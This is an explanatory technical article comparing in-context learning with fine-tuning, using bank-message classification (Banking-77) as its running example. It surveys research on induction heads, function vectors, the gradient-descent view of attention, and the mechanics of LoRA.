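# In-context learning and fine-tuning: how language models adapt from examples, and where more examples stop helping

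## Examples in the prompt and examples in training

In-context learning and fine-tuning both adapt a language model to a task using examples, which are inputs paired with their correct outputs. With in-context learning, a person puts the examples in the prompt, the text sent to the model with each question, and the model doesn't change. With fine-tuning, a person trains the model further on the examples, which changes it, and then sends it only the question. Both methods can start from the same model and the same examples. Whether the examples go into the prompt or into training affects how much each additional example helps, how much each answer costs, and how well the model handles cases unlike the examples.

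### Tokens, weights and the context window

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are short stretches of text. A common word is often a single token, while a long word splits into several. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters and that 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 English words. For any text it receives, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (the fixed list of tokens it can use) comes next. The software around the model picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. An answer to a question is therefore a continuation of the text that contains the question.

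The probability a language model gives each possible next token depends on the text so far and on the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens of text. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. After training, the weights stay fixed while the model answers. Two people who send different prompts to the same model use the same weights, so anything specific to one person's task has to be in the prompt, unless that person trains the model again.

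A model's context window, the largest number of tokens it accepts at once, limits the length of a prompt. The answer usually has to fit into the window as well. The model described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for instance, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for the input and the remaining 128,000 for the output.

### A bank's messages

A single task can illustrate both in-context learning and fine-tuning. A bank may want software to sort customer messages so that one about a lost card gets the reply for lost cards. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas et al., 2020) introduced a dataset for this task, Banking-77, which contains 13,083 customer messages, each labeled with one of 77 categories.

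The categories are similar, and some overlap. A "failed top-up" is money that never reached the account, whereas a "reverted top-up" is money that arrived and then disappeared. Single words can also mislead, as in "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?", which belongs under "link to existing card" rather than "card lost". Both a newcomer to the bank and a language model would need to see a fair number of sorted messages before getting such cases right.

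Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, drew their examples from 10,003 of these messages, about 130 per category. In their format, an example averages 27.4 tokens, excluding the longest one per cent. This is plausible, since the messages average 12 words, or 15 to 20 tokens by Google's rule, and the category name and formatting add the rest. Critics have disputed some of the dataset's labels. Bertsch and colleagues kept the original labels to keep their results comparable with earlier work, so a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer where the label is wrong.

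### The first route: examples in the prompt

A prompt with k examples is a k-shot prompt, and a prompt with none is zero-shot. Here is a 3-shot prompt in the layout that Bertsch and colleagues used. The first three messages come from the dataset, and the last is invented for the model to classify.

```
query: My physical card is not working
intent: card not working
==
query: Tell me why my topup wouldn't go through?
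intent: failed top-up
==
query: I am still waiting on my card?
intent: card arrival
==
query: My top-up went in yesterday and today it has disappeared.
intent:
```

The prompt ends with "intent:", so the most probable continuation is a category name. The prompt doesn't explain the task, so the model has to infer from three examples that it should sort messages, that the answer is a short label, and roughly what the labels look like.

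The model cannot pick up the right answer from the three examples, since "reverted top-up" does not occur among them. A prompt needs at least 77 examples to include every category once. If all categories were equally common, covering them with randomly drawn examples would take about 380 draws on average. This is one reason why more examples can keep helping for longer on a task with many categories than on a task with two or three. Bertsch and colleagues also restricted the model's output to the 77 valid names, because a model that has seen few examples may otherwise invent a category.

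Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, put the procedure into a formula. Let x be the new message, Y the set of possible answers, C the examples (with an instruction, if there is one) and M the model. The model gives each candidate y a score, and the prediction is the candidate with the highest score:

```
prediction = the y in Y with the highest score f_M(y, C, x)
```

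The examples appear only in C. M is the same before and after.

### The second route: examples in training

For fine-tuning, the same three examples become training pairs:

| Input | Correct output |
|---|---|
| My physical card is not working | card not working |
| Tell me why my topup wouldn't go through? | failed top-up |
| I am still waiting on my card? | card arrival |

Datasets usually come in this form. In the copy of Banking-77 on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, the message about the missing card is a line of text labeled 11, the number for "card arrival".

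Training goes through the pairs in small batches. The model computes its probabilities for the output, the algorithm measures how far they are from the correct output, and it then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. One pass over all the pairs is an epoch, and a training run normally takes several. In full fine-tuning all the weights may change, while LoRA, a cheaper variant, freezes them and trains a small added set of numbers. The result is a new model, M′, and the formula becomes:

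```
prediction = the y in Y with the highest score f_M′(y, x)
```

C has gone. Whatever the examples contributed now sits in M′, and the prompt for a new message contains only the message.

The difference matters little with three examples but a great deal with 1,000. At 27.4 tokens each, 1,000 examples add about 27,000 tokens to every prompt, and the model has to process them again for each message it sorts. Training processes the same 27,000 tokens once per pass. Bertsch and colleagues trained for 30 epochs, which on 1,000 examples comes to about 820,000 tokens. Prompting reaches that total by the thirtieth customer message. This comparison somewhat understates the computation training needs, because a training step must also calculate the change to the weights.

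Providers have made it cheaper to put examples in the prompt by caching, which means storing the processed form of text that appears in every prompt. OpenAI charges 10 dollars per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and 1 dollar per million for cached ones. Including the 1,000 examples in 10,000 messages therefore costs roughly 2,700 dollars without caching and 270 dollars with it, before the charge for writing the cache. Cached examples still take up 27,000 tokens of the context window. OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-6 Astra, so customers who want to use that model can only put their examples in the prompt.

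### The learning curve

A learning curve plots accuracy against the number of examples. The sketch below uses invented figures for a task like Banking-77. P marks accuracy with the examples in the prompt, and T marks accuracy after training on the same number of examples.

```
accuracy (%)
 90 |                                               T     T
 80 |                                   P     P     P
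 70 |                             P           T           P
 60 |                       P           T
 50 |           P
 40 |                 P           T
 30 |     P                 T
    +------------------------------------------------------
          0     5    10    50   100   500  1000  2000  4000
                         number of examples
```

On the P curve, accuracy rises from 30% with no examples to 80% with 500, then stays level up to 2,000. This leveling off, where further examples add little or nothing, is called saturation. To compare models and tasks more precisely, Bertsch and colleagues define the saturation point as the smallest number of examples tested at which the model reaches 95% of its own best accuracy. On the P curve, that threshold is 95% of 80%, or 76%, so the saturation point is 500. The result depends on which numbers of examples the researchers tested, and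 it might have been lower if they had also tried 300. It is also relative to the model's own best score, so a model can saturate early simply because it never gets very good.

The P curve is also non-monotonic, with accuracy falling twice as examples are added. Accuracy drops from 50% to 40% between 5 and 10 examples, then recovers, and drops again after 2,000. At the second drop, the prompt has reached its context-length ceiling, the length beyond which further examples lower accuracy. This ceiling is about 55,000 tokens, a small fraction of a one-million-token window, so a prompt can become too long for good results well before it fills the window. The two drops may have different causes.

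The two curves meet between 1,000 and 2,000 examples. This is the crossover point, where fine-tuning starts to beat in-context learning on the same task. Whether a crossover exists, and where, depends on the model, the task, the kind of training and how the prompt examples are chosen. Picking the examples most similar to each new message (example retrieval) can raise the P curve and move the crossover to the right.

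### From 2,048 tokens to a million

Few-shot prompting became prominent with GPT-3. Brown and colleagues tested the model with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, without changing its weights for any task. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, an older model with about 340 million weights, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples, and the best fine-tuned model of the time scored 89.0. GPT-3's result with so few examples was striking in 2020, but it was a much larger model than BERT-Large. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3, so their results don't show whether prompting or fine-tuning would have worked better for it.

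Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy did not always rise with each added example. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no example, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Part of the drop may be due to the prompt format, which was different in the zero-shot test. Brown and colleagues suggested that the model needs several examples before it recognises the fill-in-the-blank pattern. In general, they found that more examples were "usually but not always better", and where they could, they tried a few different numbers of examples on separate data before choosing one.

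GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, enough for 74 examples of Banking-77's average length, or fewer than one per category. Google's *Long context* traces the growth since then through models with windows of 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens to Gemini's one million. Windows of this size are now ordinary. All four current models in Anthropic's *Models overview* have one, including the cheapest, Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for tasks such as classification. Banking-77's 10,003 examples come to about 274,000 tokens, slightly more than a quarter of such a window.

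In a guide for developers, Google recommends trying prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples if results are not yet good enough, and writes that this can perform similarly to fine-tuning. It also warns that accuracy drops when a model has to find several pieces of information, rather than one, in a long prompt. Google benefits when customers use long prompts, so its advice needs checking against measurements on particular tasks.

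In 2020, someone with 10,003 messages sorted into categories could fit fewer than one in a hundred of them into a prompt and had to train a model to use the rest. Now all of them can be put in a prompt or used for training. Choosing between the two methods requires knowing how each uses examples to improve answers, when more examples stop helping, and which method works better for a given task and number of examples.

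## How a model uses examples placed in the prompt

Examples in the prompt don't change the model's weights, so they can only affect its output through the computation it runs over the text. Some researchers study that computation by examining the internals of trained language models and disabling parts of them. Others try to work out which learning algorithm the computation is equivalent to, mostly using small models trained on simple mathematical tasks. Their answers lead to different expectations about what another example will add.

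### Attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Meta's LLaMA-7B), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. The closer the match, the more likely that token is to come next.

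Attention is the only step at which the vector for a new question can pick up anything from the examples before it. It runs in parallel units called heads, of which the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 has 1,024, spread over 32 layers. From each token's vector a head computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token j with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into shares that add up to 1, and sums the values in those proportions:

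```
output at j  =  sum over i of  share(j, i) × value_i

share(j, i)  =  exp(query_j · key_i) / sum over m of exp(query_j · key_m)
```

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, which gives a large number when the vectors point the same way. Three tokens with comparison scores of 2, 1 and 0 get shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output consists mostly of the first token's value. Training fixes the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, but the shares depend on the prompt, so a model with frozen weights can respond differently to different examples.

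### Induction heads

The simplest known circuit for using earlier text is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. An induction head attends mostly to whatever token followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes that token more likely to come next. The 3-shot bank prompt ends with "intent:". Earlier occurrences of "intent:" were followed by "card not working", "failed top-up" and "card arrival", so an induction head at the final colon attends to the beginnings of those labels and makes them more probable.

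The circuit needs two heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token's vector some information about the token before it. The vector for "failed" then includes information about the colon that preceded it, and the induction head, whose query at the final position represents a colon, finds a match there. To measure how strongly a head behaves this way, researchers feed the model the same string of random tokens twice in a row. They use random tokens so that knowledge of language can't help. During the second copy, they record how much attention the head gives to the token that followed the current one in the first copy.

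Repeating a pattern in a prompt makes a model more likely to continue it. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in a prompt for LLaMA-7B, and the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They then kept only two tokens constant and replaced everything around them with random tokens at each repetition. When the two tokens were adjacent, the first came to predict the second with a probability of about 0.4 after several repetitions. When other tokens separated them, the probability was about 0.2, whatever the distance. Models probably learn this from ordinary text. In a copy of the English Wikipedia with 5.7 billion tokens, the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again, and a model trained to predict the next token learns this regularity.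 Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue that any training text in which earlier words help to predict later ones will produce some form of in-context learning. They count working out what a pronoun refers to as a simple case.

The model learns the format of an answer from links of this kind. Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B worked examples from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with the questions and the text of the options masked. The model still answered with A, B, C or D as reliably as before. When they replaced the recurring option names and the word "Answer:" with equivalents, it did so much less reliably. The same links can also mislead the model. After examples that kept repeating "True" as the answer, LLaMA-65B labelled a sentence about a 5% fall in a newspaper's circulation revenue as positive news.

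### Function vectors

Copying cannot explain every success. If a prompt pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo and then gives Peru, the right answer occurs nowhere in the prompt, so something inside the model has to carry the relation "capital of". Todd, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of heads carry a compact representation of the task, which they call a function vector. The procedure for finding one, as Yin and Steinhardt later applied it, goes as follows:

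1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples of one task, and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task.
3. Rerun the shuffled prompts with one head's output replaced by its recorded average, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes. This is the head's function-vector score.
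4. Take the heads with the highest scores and add up their average outputs. The sum is the function vector for the task.

To test whether this vector stands for the task, researchers add it to the model's internal vectors while the model processes a prompt without usable examples. The model still carries out the task to a large extent. The task vector of Hendel and colleagues is a closely related method that skips the selection of heads. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that this method takes the model's whole internal vector after the examples and inserts that instead.

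In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the function vector from a prompt with several examples is close to a weighted sum of the vectors that each example produces alone. Working mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, they obtained these single vectors by blocking attention so that the last token could draw on only one example at a time. The weighted sum accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation in the full prompt's vector on average, in prompts of 3, 5 and 10 examples, and a smaller check with 20 examples gave a similar result. When they inserted the sum into prompts without examples, it restored most of the accuracy that the full prompt's vector restored.

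With ordinary prompts, later examples get more attention than earlier ones, and this difference shrinks as the prompt grows, because each example's representation also includes information from the examples before it. Entang Wang and colleagues then mixed in ambiguous examples, which fit more than one rule. For instance, a word that is left unchanged fits both "copy the word" and a rule that changes only certain letters. With two ambiguous examples for every clear one, the function-vector heads shifted their attention toward the clear ones, and the shift was stronger when the examples could influence one another's representations.

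In three models of the open Pythia family, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) identifies function-vector heads that respond to the task shown in the prompt but push the prediction away from the correct answer. The model's output depends on the balance between these heads and the ones that support the correct answer.

### Which heads do the work

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In each model they took the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 2% with the highest function-vector scores, about 20 heads of each kind in the largest models. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. The scores are still related, since a typical function-vector head has a higher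 induction score than 90 to 95% of the heads in its model.

They then ablated the heads, replacing each chosen head's output with its average over many tasks to remove whatever the head had gathered from the particular prompt, and measured how much accuracy fell. Each prompt held 10 examples and a new question. Accuracy was averaged over 19 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or an antonym, with 100 prompts per task. They chose the function-vector heads on 26 other tasks, so the heads were not picked for their effect on the test tasks.

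Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than disabling induction heads, and that the gap was wider in larger models. Disabling induction heads also lowered accuracy, but mostly because some of them score high on both measures. When the researchers spared the top 2% of function-vector heads and disabled only the remaining induction heads, models with more than a billion weights lost about as much accuracy as they did when heads were disabled at random. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, the two kinds mattered about equally.

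Much of the conflict between Yin and Steinhardt's results and those of Olsson and colleagues comes from what each group measured. Olsson's group defined in-context learning as the difference between a model's error on the 500th token of a text and its error on the 50th, which shows how much the additional earlier text helps. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights. So induction heads help a model continue a long document, while its accuracy on a task shown by 10 examples depends mainly on function-vector heads.

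Induction heads and function-vector heads are also connected in training. In published snapshots of the Pythia models from different points in training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, but no induction head had started as a function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy helps models develop the more abstract circuit, though they note that some function-vector heads never scored high on induction.

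### Recognising a task and learning one

A function vector could point to a task the model learned from its training text, or it could hold a rule the model worked out from the examples. To tell these apart, researchers change the answers in the examples.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct answers in the prompt's examples with random picks from the possible answers. They used 16 examples per prompt, 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, and six models of up to 175 billion weights, each tested with two ways of scoring answers. Accuracy dropped by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In three of the four cases they examined in detail, prompts in which every answer was wrong still kept 92 to 100% of the gain from having examples. The exception was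 GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, which lost nearly 10% on classification but still did better than with no examples.

Min and colleagues found that pairing each input with its correct answer mattered much less than other features of the examples. When they replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences, most models lost 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as answers lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under the standard way of scoring. The examples evidently helped by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how the two are laid out.

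Most of these experiments used models of up to 13 billion weights. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, repeated the test across a wider range of sizes and added a third condition. Applied to the bank's messages, the conditions would look like this:

| Condition | Answer shown for "I am still waiting on my card?" | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
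| Correct | card arrival | what it already knows, and the pairing |
| Random | failed top-up | what it already knows |
| Abstract | 41 | the pairing |

In the abstract condition, the prompt contains no instructions, and each category gets an arbitrary number, letter or symbol that is newly assigned for every prompt. The model can do well only by working out from the examples which messages go with which label. Pan and colleagues call this task learning. They use "task recognition" for success when the answers in the examples are random, since the model can only have identified a familiar task and used what it already knew.

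The experiments used 16 classification datasets and three model families, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, with sizes from 350 million to 175 billion weights. Task recognition appeared even in the smallest models. Given eight examples with random answers, the smallest GPT-3 scored about 10 points above chance. But accuracy with random answers stayed roughly flat as the models grew and the prompts got longer. When the examples used abstract answers, such as arbitrary numbers, large models improved steadily with more examples, while small models improved little. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT-66B did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the real answers. Improvement was slower on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

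Pan and colleagues point out that their abstract condition may not isolate learning completely. Because the messages marked 41 are all about late cards, a model could link the number to a category it learned in training, which would be a more elaborate form of recognition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

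In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible for task recognition and task learning in newer open models, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Yi. The largest had 34 billion weights. They scored a head as a recognition head if its output pointed toward the set of possible answers as a whole, and as a learning head if it favored the correct answer over the others. With eight examples in the prompt, nearly 100% of Llama 3 8B's answers came from the set shown in the examples. Disabling the top 3% of recognition heads cut this to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Disabling the top 3% of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but left most answers inside the set.

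In the same tests, disabling the top induction heads hurt performance nearly as much as disabling the recognition heads, which seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. However, Yang and colleagues' induction heads overlap heavily with their recognition heads, and Yin and Steinhardt removed this kind of overlap before testing. All seven of Yang and colleagues' main datasets also have a short, fixed list of answers, so copying an answer from the prompt helps a lot. When Yang and colleagues had the model write film reviews with a given sentiment, a task with no such list, vectors from learning heads helped more than vectors from recognition heads.

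### Attention as gradient descent

In task learning, a model learns a new rule without changing its weights. One proposal is that attention does this by carrying out the same procedure as training. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed how this can work for linear regression in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. The prompt contains N pairs (x_i, y_i), all produced by one hidden rule of the form y = Wx, and the model has to predict y for a new input x_test.

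An ordinary learning program would start with some guess W₀, measure its squared error on the N pairs and correct W₀ slightly, as fine-tuning does with a model's weights. Such a correction is a step of gradient descent:

```
ΔW  =  (η/N) × sum over i of  (y_i − W₀ x_i) x_iᵀ
```

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. After the step, the prediction for the new input changes by ΔW times x_test:

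```
ΔW x_test  =  (η/N) × sum over i of  (y_i − W₀ x_i) × (x_i · x_test)
```

The right-hand side has the form of attention. Each example contributes its remaining error, in proportion to how well its input matches the new one. A head does this calculation if its query is x_test, its keys are the x_i, its values are the errors y_i − W₀x_i, and a final matrix multiplies the result by η/N. The only difference from the attention formula is that the weights are the raw products x_i · x_test instead of shares that add up to 1.

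Suppose the hidden rule is y = 2x, the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new input is 3. Let the starting guess for the multiplier be 0 and η be 0.2, so that η/N is 0.1. Gradient descent changes the guess by 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, which gives a prediction of 1 × 3 = 3. An attention layer computes the same prediction directly, as 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. The layer also updates the examples, replacing 2 and 4 with the remaining errors, 1 and 2. A second layer then adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, for a prediction of 4.5, and a third brings it to 5.25, closer to the correct answer of 6. Each layer performs one step of gradient descent while the model's own weights stay fixed.

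Von Oswald and colleagues also trained such a layer on a stream of random regression problems, each with 10 examples and 10 input numbers. Its error matched that of one gradient descent step, and its weights matched the construction, apart from rescalings that don't affect the output. Models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent by also correcting for the shape of the error surface. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) describes transformers that converge even faster, at the rate of methods that use curvature as well as slope. Akyürek and colleagues independently proved that a transformer can run gradient descent and can compute the exact solution of ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small. Dai and colleagues drew a parallel between a simplified form of attention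 and gradient descent, reported similarities between in-context learning and fine-tuning in GPT models on language tasks, and described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

### Objections from real language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that readers tend to conclude too much from this earlier work. It shows that some set of weights makes a transformer behave like gradient descent, but not whether training on ordinary text produces such weights.

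Researchers trained the regression models only on regression problems laid out as pairs, then tested them on the same kind of prompt. A language model instead picks up in-context learning while training on ordinary text. The construction also requires weights unlike those in real models. For a model with LLaMA-7B's vector size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices would have to be zero, but Shen and colleagues found far fewer values near zero in LLaMA's matrices. The factor η/N is another problem because it changes with the number of examples, while the matrix that has to contain it is fixed. With no examples, the factor would be infinite. Across snapshots of GPT-J from its training, the weights kept changing while the model's ability to use examples stayed about the same, so that ability does not depend on one special setting of the weights.

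Shen and colleagues' most general objection is that a language model reads from left to right, so its answer can change when the same examples come in a different order, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch averages the examples' errors and is unaffected by order. They gave LLaMA-7B eight news classification examples in ten different orders and found that its predictions varied with order to a different degree than they did after training on the same examples, even with training methods that process examples one after another and are therefore sensitive to order. Across datasets and numbers of examples, prompting and training also changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis. Small transformers do learn to behave as if they run gradient descent when trained only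 on regression, but the evidence that a model sorting a bank's messages runs it inside its layers is weak.

### The prompt as a temporary change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, connect prompts and weights without assuming any particular learning algorithm. They look at the point where a layer's attention output enters the feed-forward network, whose first step is to multiply that output by a weight matrix W. Let A(x) be the attention output for a question x on its own, and A(C, x) the output when the examples C come before it. With the examples, the network receives W A(C, x). Dherin and colleagues ask which changed matrix, W + ΔW, would produce the same result from the question alone. The smallest change that does so is:

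```
ΔW  =  W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|²
```

Multiplying ΔW by A(x) gives W(A(C, x) − A(x)), the effect of the examples, because A(x)ᵀA(x) cancels the |A(x)|² in the denominator. For example, if W leaves its input unchanged and the examples change A(x) = (1, 0) to (1, 1), then ΔW is all zeros except for a single 1, which adds the input's first number to its second. The changed matrix, W + ΔW, turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) but leaves (0, 1) unchanged, since ΔW affects only inputs that are not orthogonal to A(x).

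Every row of ΔW is a multiple of the same vector, so the matrix has rank 1, the lowest rank that any change can have. A real transformer adds each part's output to that part's input, so the examples also have the effect of adding a fixed vector at the end of the layer. This is the same operation as inserting a function vector, and Dherin and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of finding describe one effect. They computed the changes for every layer of a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, then ran the changed model without the examples. Its outputs matched those of the original model with the examples to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends an earlier version of the result to every position in the prompt and to later layers, and again tests it on regression.

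The formula holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained model, so it does not explain why examples help. Dherin and colleagues show that the sequence of changes made as the model processes each token can be written as gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this is true of any sequence of additive changes. Their comparison with actual training is better evidence. In the regression model, the implied changes and the changes from fine-tuning on the same examples pointed in similar directions and reduced the error in similar ways.

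Shen and colleagues' objection about order does not apply here, because the formula reproduces whatever the model does, including its sensitivity to order. A more important limit for the comparison with fine-tuning is that ΔW depends on the question as well as the examples. Each new customer message, and even each token in it, has its own ΔW, whereas fine-tuning has to find one change to the weights that works for all of them.

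### What one more example should add

The evidence for these accounts comes from short prompts. Yin and Steinhardt used 10 examples, Entang Wang and colleagues up to 20, and Pan and colleagues up to 32. Applying these accounts to prompts with hundreds of examples is therefore extrapolation.

If a model mainly copies answers from the prompt, an example helps most when it shows an answer the prompt doesn't already contain. Once every answer has appeared, further examples mostly reinforce the most frequent answers, and an uneven mix could bias predictions toward them.

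Function vectors suggest early saturation for a different reason. A head's attention shares always add up to 1, so each new example reduces the shares of the earlier ones. If all the examples show the same task clearly, the tenth changes the average very little. One clear example among several ambiguous ones could change it a lot, which suggests that the choice of examples matters more than their number.

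The division into recognition and learning has the most direct support. Min and colleagues found little further gain beyond eight examples, whether the answers were correct or random. Recognition would produce this result because a model needs to identify a familiar task only once. In Pan and colleagues' abstract condition, a large model keeps improving with more examples, which fits learning, because each example provides information the model couldn't already have had. Sorting the bank's messages falls between the two. A category name such as "card arrival" is easy to understand, but only examples can show where a message about a found card belongs.

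Under the gradient descent account, the number of useful examples depends on how much of the rule is unknown. In von Oswald and colleagues' regression problems, which have 10 unknown coefficients and no noise, 10 independent examples determine the rule, so an eleventh adds no information. But each gradient descent step takes a layer, and the number of layers is fixed, so the model cannot take more steps when the prompt is longer. It could therefore stop improving before it has used all the information in the examples.

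Dherin and colleagues' formula doesn't indicate whether an example improves accuracy, because it applies just as exactly to misleading examples as to helpful ones. In their regression experiments, each additional token changed the implied weights less as the prompt grew, with the changes shrinking smoothly toward zero. The changes stayed erratic when they replaced attention with a recurrent network, an older design that reads text through a single running summary. Shrinking changes would make the learning curve level off, even if the model had not yet learned everything the examples could show it.

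## How fine-tuning and LoRA store examples in the weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through many small steps of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues' regression models carried out the same procedure inside their layers, but their weights stayed fixed.

### One training step

Take the message "I am still waiting on my card?", whose correct label is "card arrival". A training step goes as follows:

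1. The model reads the message and computes the probability of each token of the correct label. If "card" gets a probability of 0.2 and "arrival", coming after it, gets 0.5, the whole label has a probability of 0.1.
2. The training program turns this probability into a loss, its negative logarithm. Here the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, and a probability of 1 would give a loss of 0. Usually only the tokens of the answer count toward the loss, not those of the message.
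3. Working backward from the last layer to the first, the program computes the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly.
4. The program multiplies each weight's gradient by the learning rate, a small number such as 0.00003, and subtracts the result from the weight.

In practice, the program averages the gradient over a batch of examples. The usual algorithm, AdamW, also scales each weight's step based on the size of its recent gradients. In batches of 8, one epoch takes 125 steps for 1,000 messages and two steps for 16.

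A very small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the last layer has to choose between "card arrival" and "card not working", and the earlier layers have turned the message into the vector (1, 2). The last layer multiplies this vector by a weight matrix W to get a score for each label, then turns the scores into probabilities. If W starts at zero, both labels get 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The gradient is the error in the probabilities times the input:

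```
gradient for W  =  (0.5 − 1, 0.5 − 0)ᵀ × (1, 2)  =  | −0.5  −1 |

|  0.5   1 |
```

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first row of W becomes (0.05, 0.1) and the second (−0.05, −0.1). The same message now gets a score of 0.25 for "card arrival" and −0.25 for the other label, so the probability of "card arrival" rises to 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47.

W now gives a higher probability to "card arrival" for any vector that points roughly the same way as (1, 2), but it contains no copy of the message. A message with the vector (2, 1) gets 0.60 for that label although the model never trained on it, while one with the vector (2, −1), at right angles to the trained one, stays at 0.5. Fine-tuning generalises through this overlap, which is also how training on one task can disturb another.

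The step also shrinks as the model improves. At a probability of 0.5 the error was 0.5, but at 0.99 it is 0.01, so an example that the model already answers correctly and confidently barely changes the weights.

### LoRA

Full fine-tuning applies this procedure to every weight. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a common size in models with 7 or 8 billion weights, has about 16.8 million of them, and AdamW keeps running averages for each. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues proposed in 2021, leaves the matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

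```
W′  =  W + (α/r) B A

W :  4,096 × 4,096  =  16,777,216 weights, frozen
B :  4,096 × 16     =      65,536 weights, trained
A :     16 × 4,096  =      65,536 weights, trained
```

At rank r = 16, training changes 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer than W contains. For a matrix of any shape, the count is r times the sum of its two dimensions. A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. The change is scaled by α/r, so the common choice α = 32 doubles it at rank 16. The trained A and B matrices form an adapter, which users can save as a small file and load onto the original model.

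LoRA also needs less computation than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that offers fine-tuning as a service, counts the multiplications for an N by N weight matrix W. Running the model takes N², passing the gradient back to the layer below takes another N², and computing the gradient for W takes a third N². LoRA skips the last step and adds 6Nr multiplications for its thin matrices. For N = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

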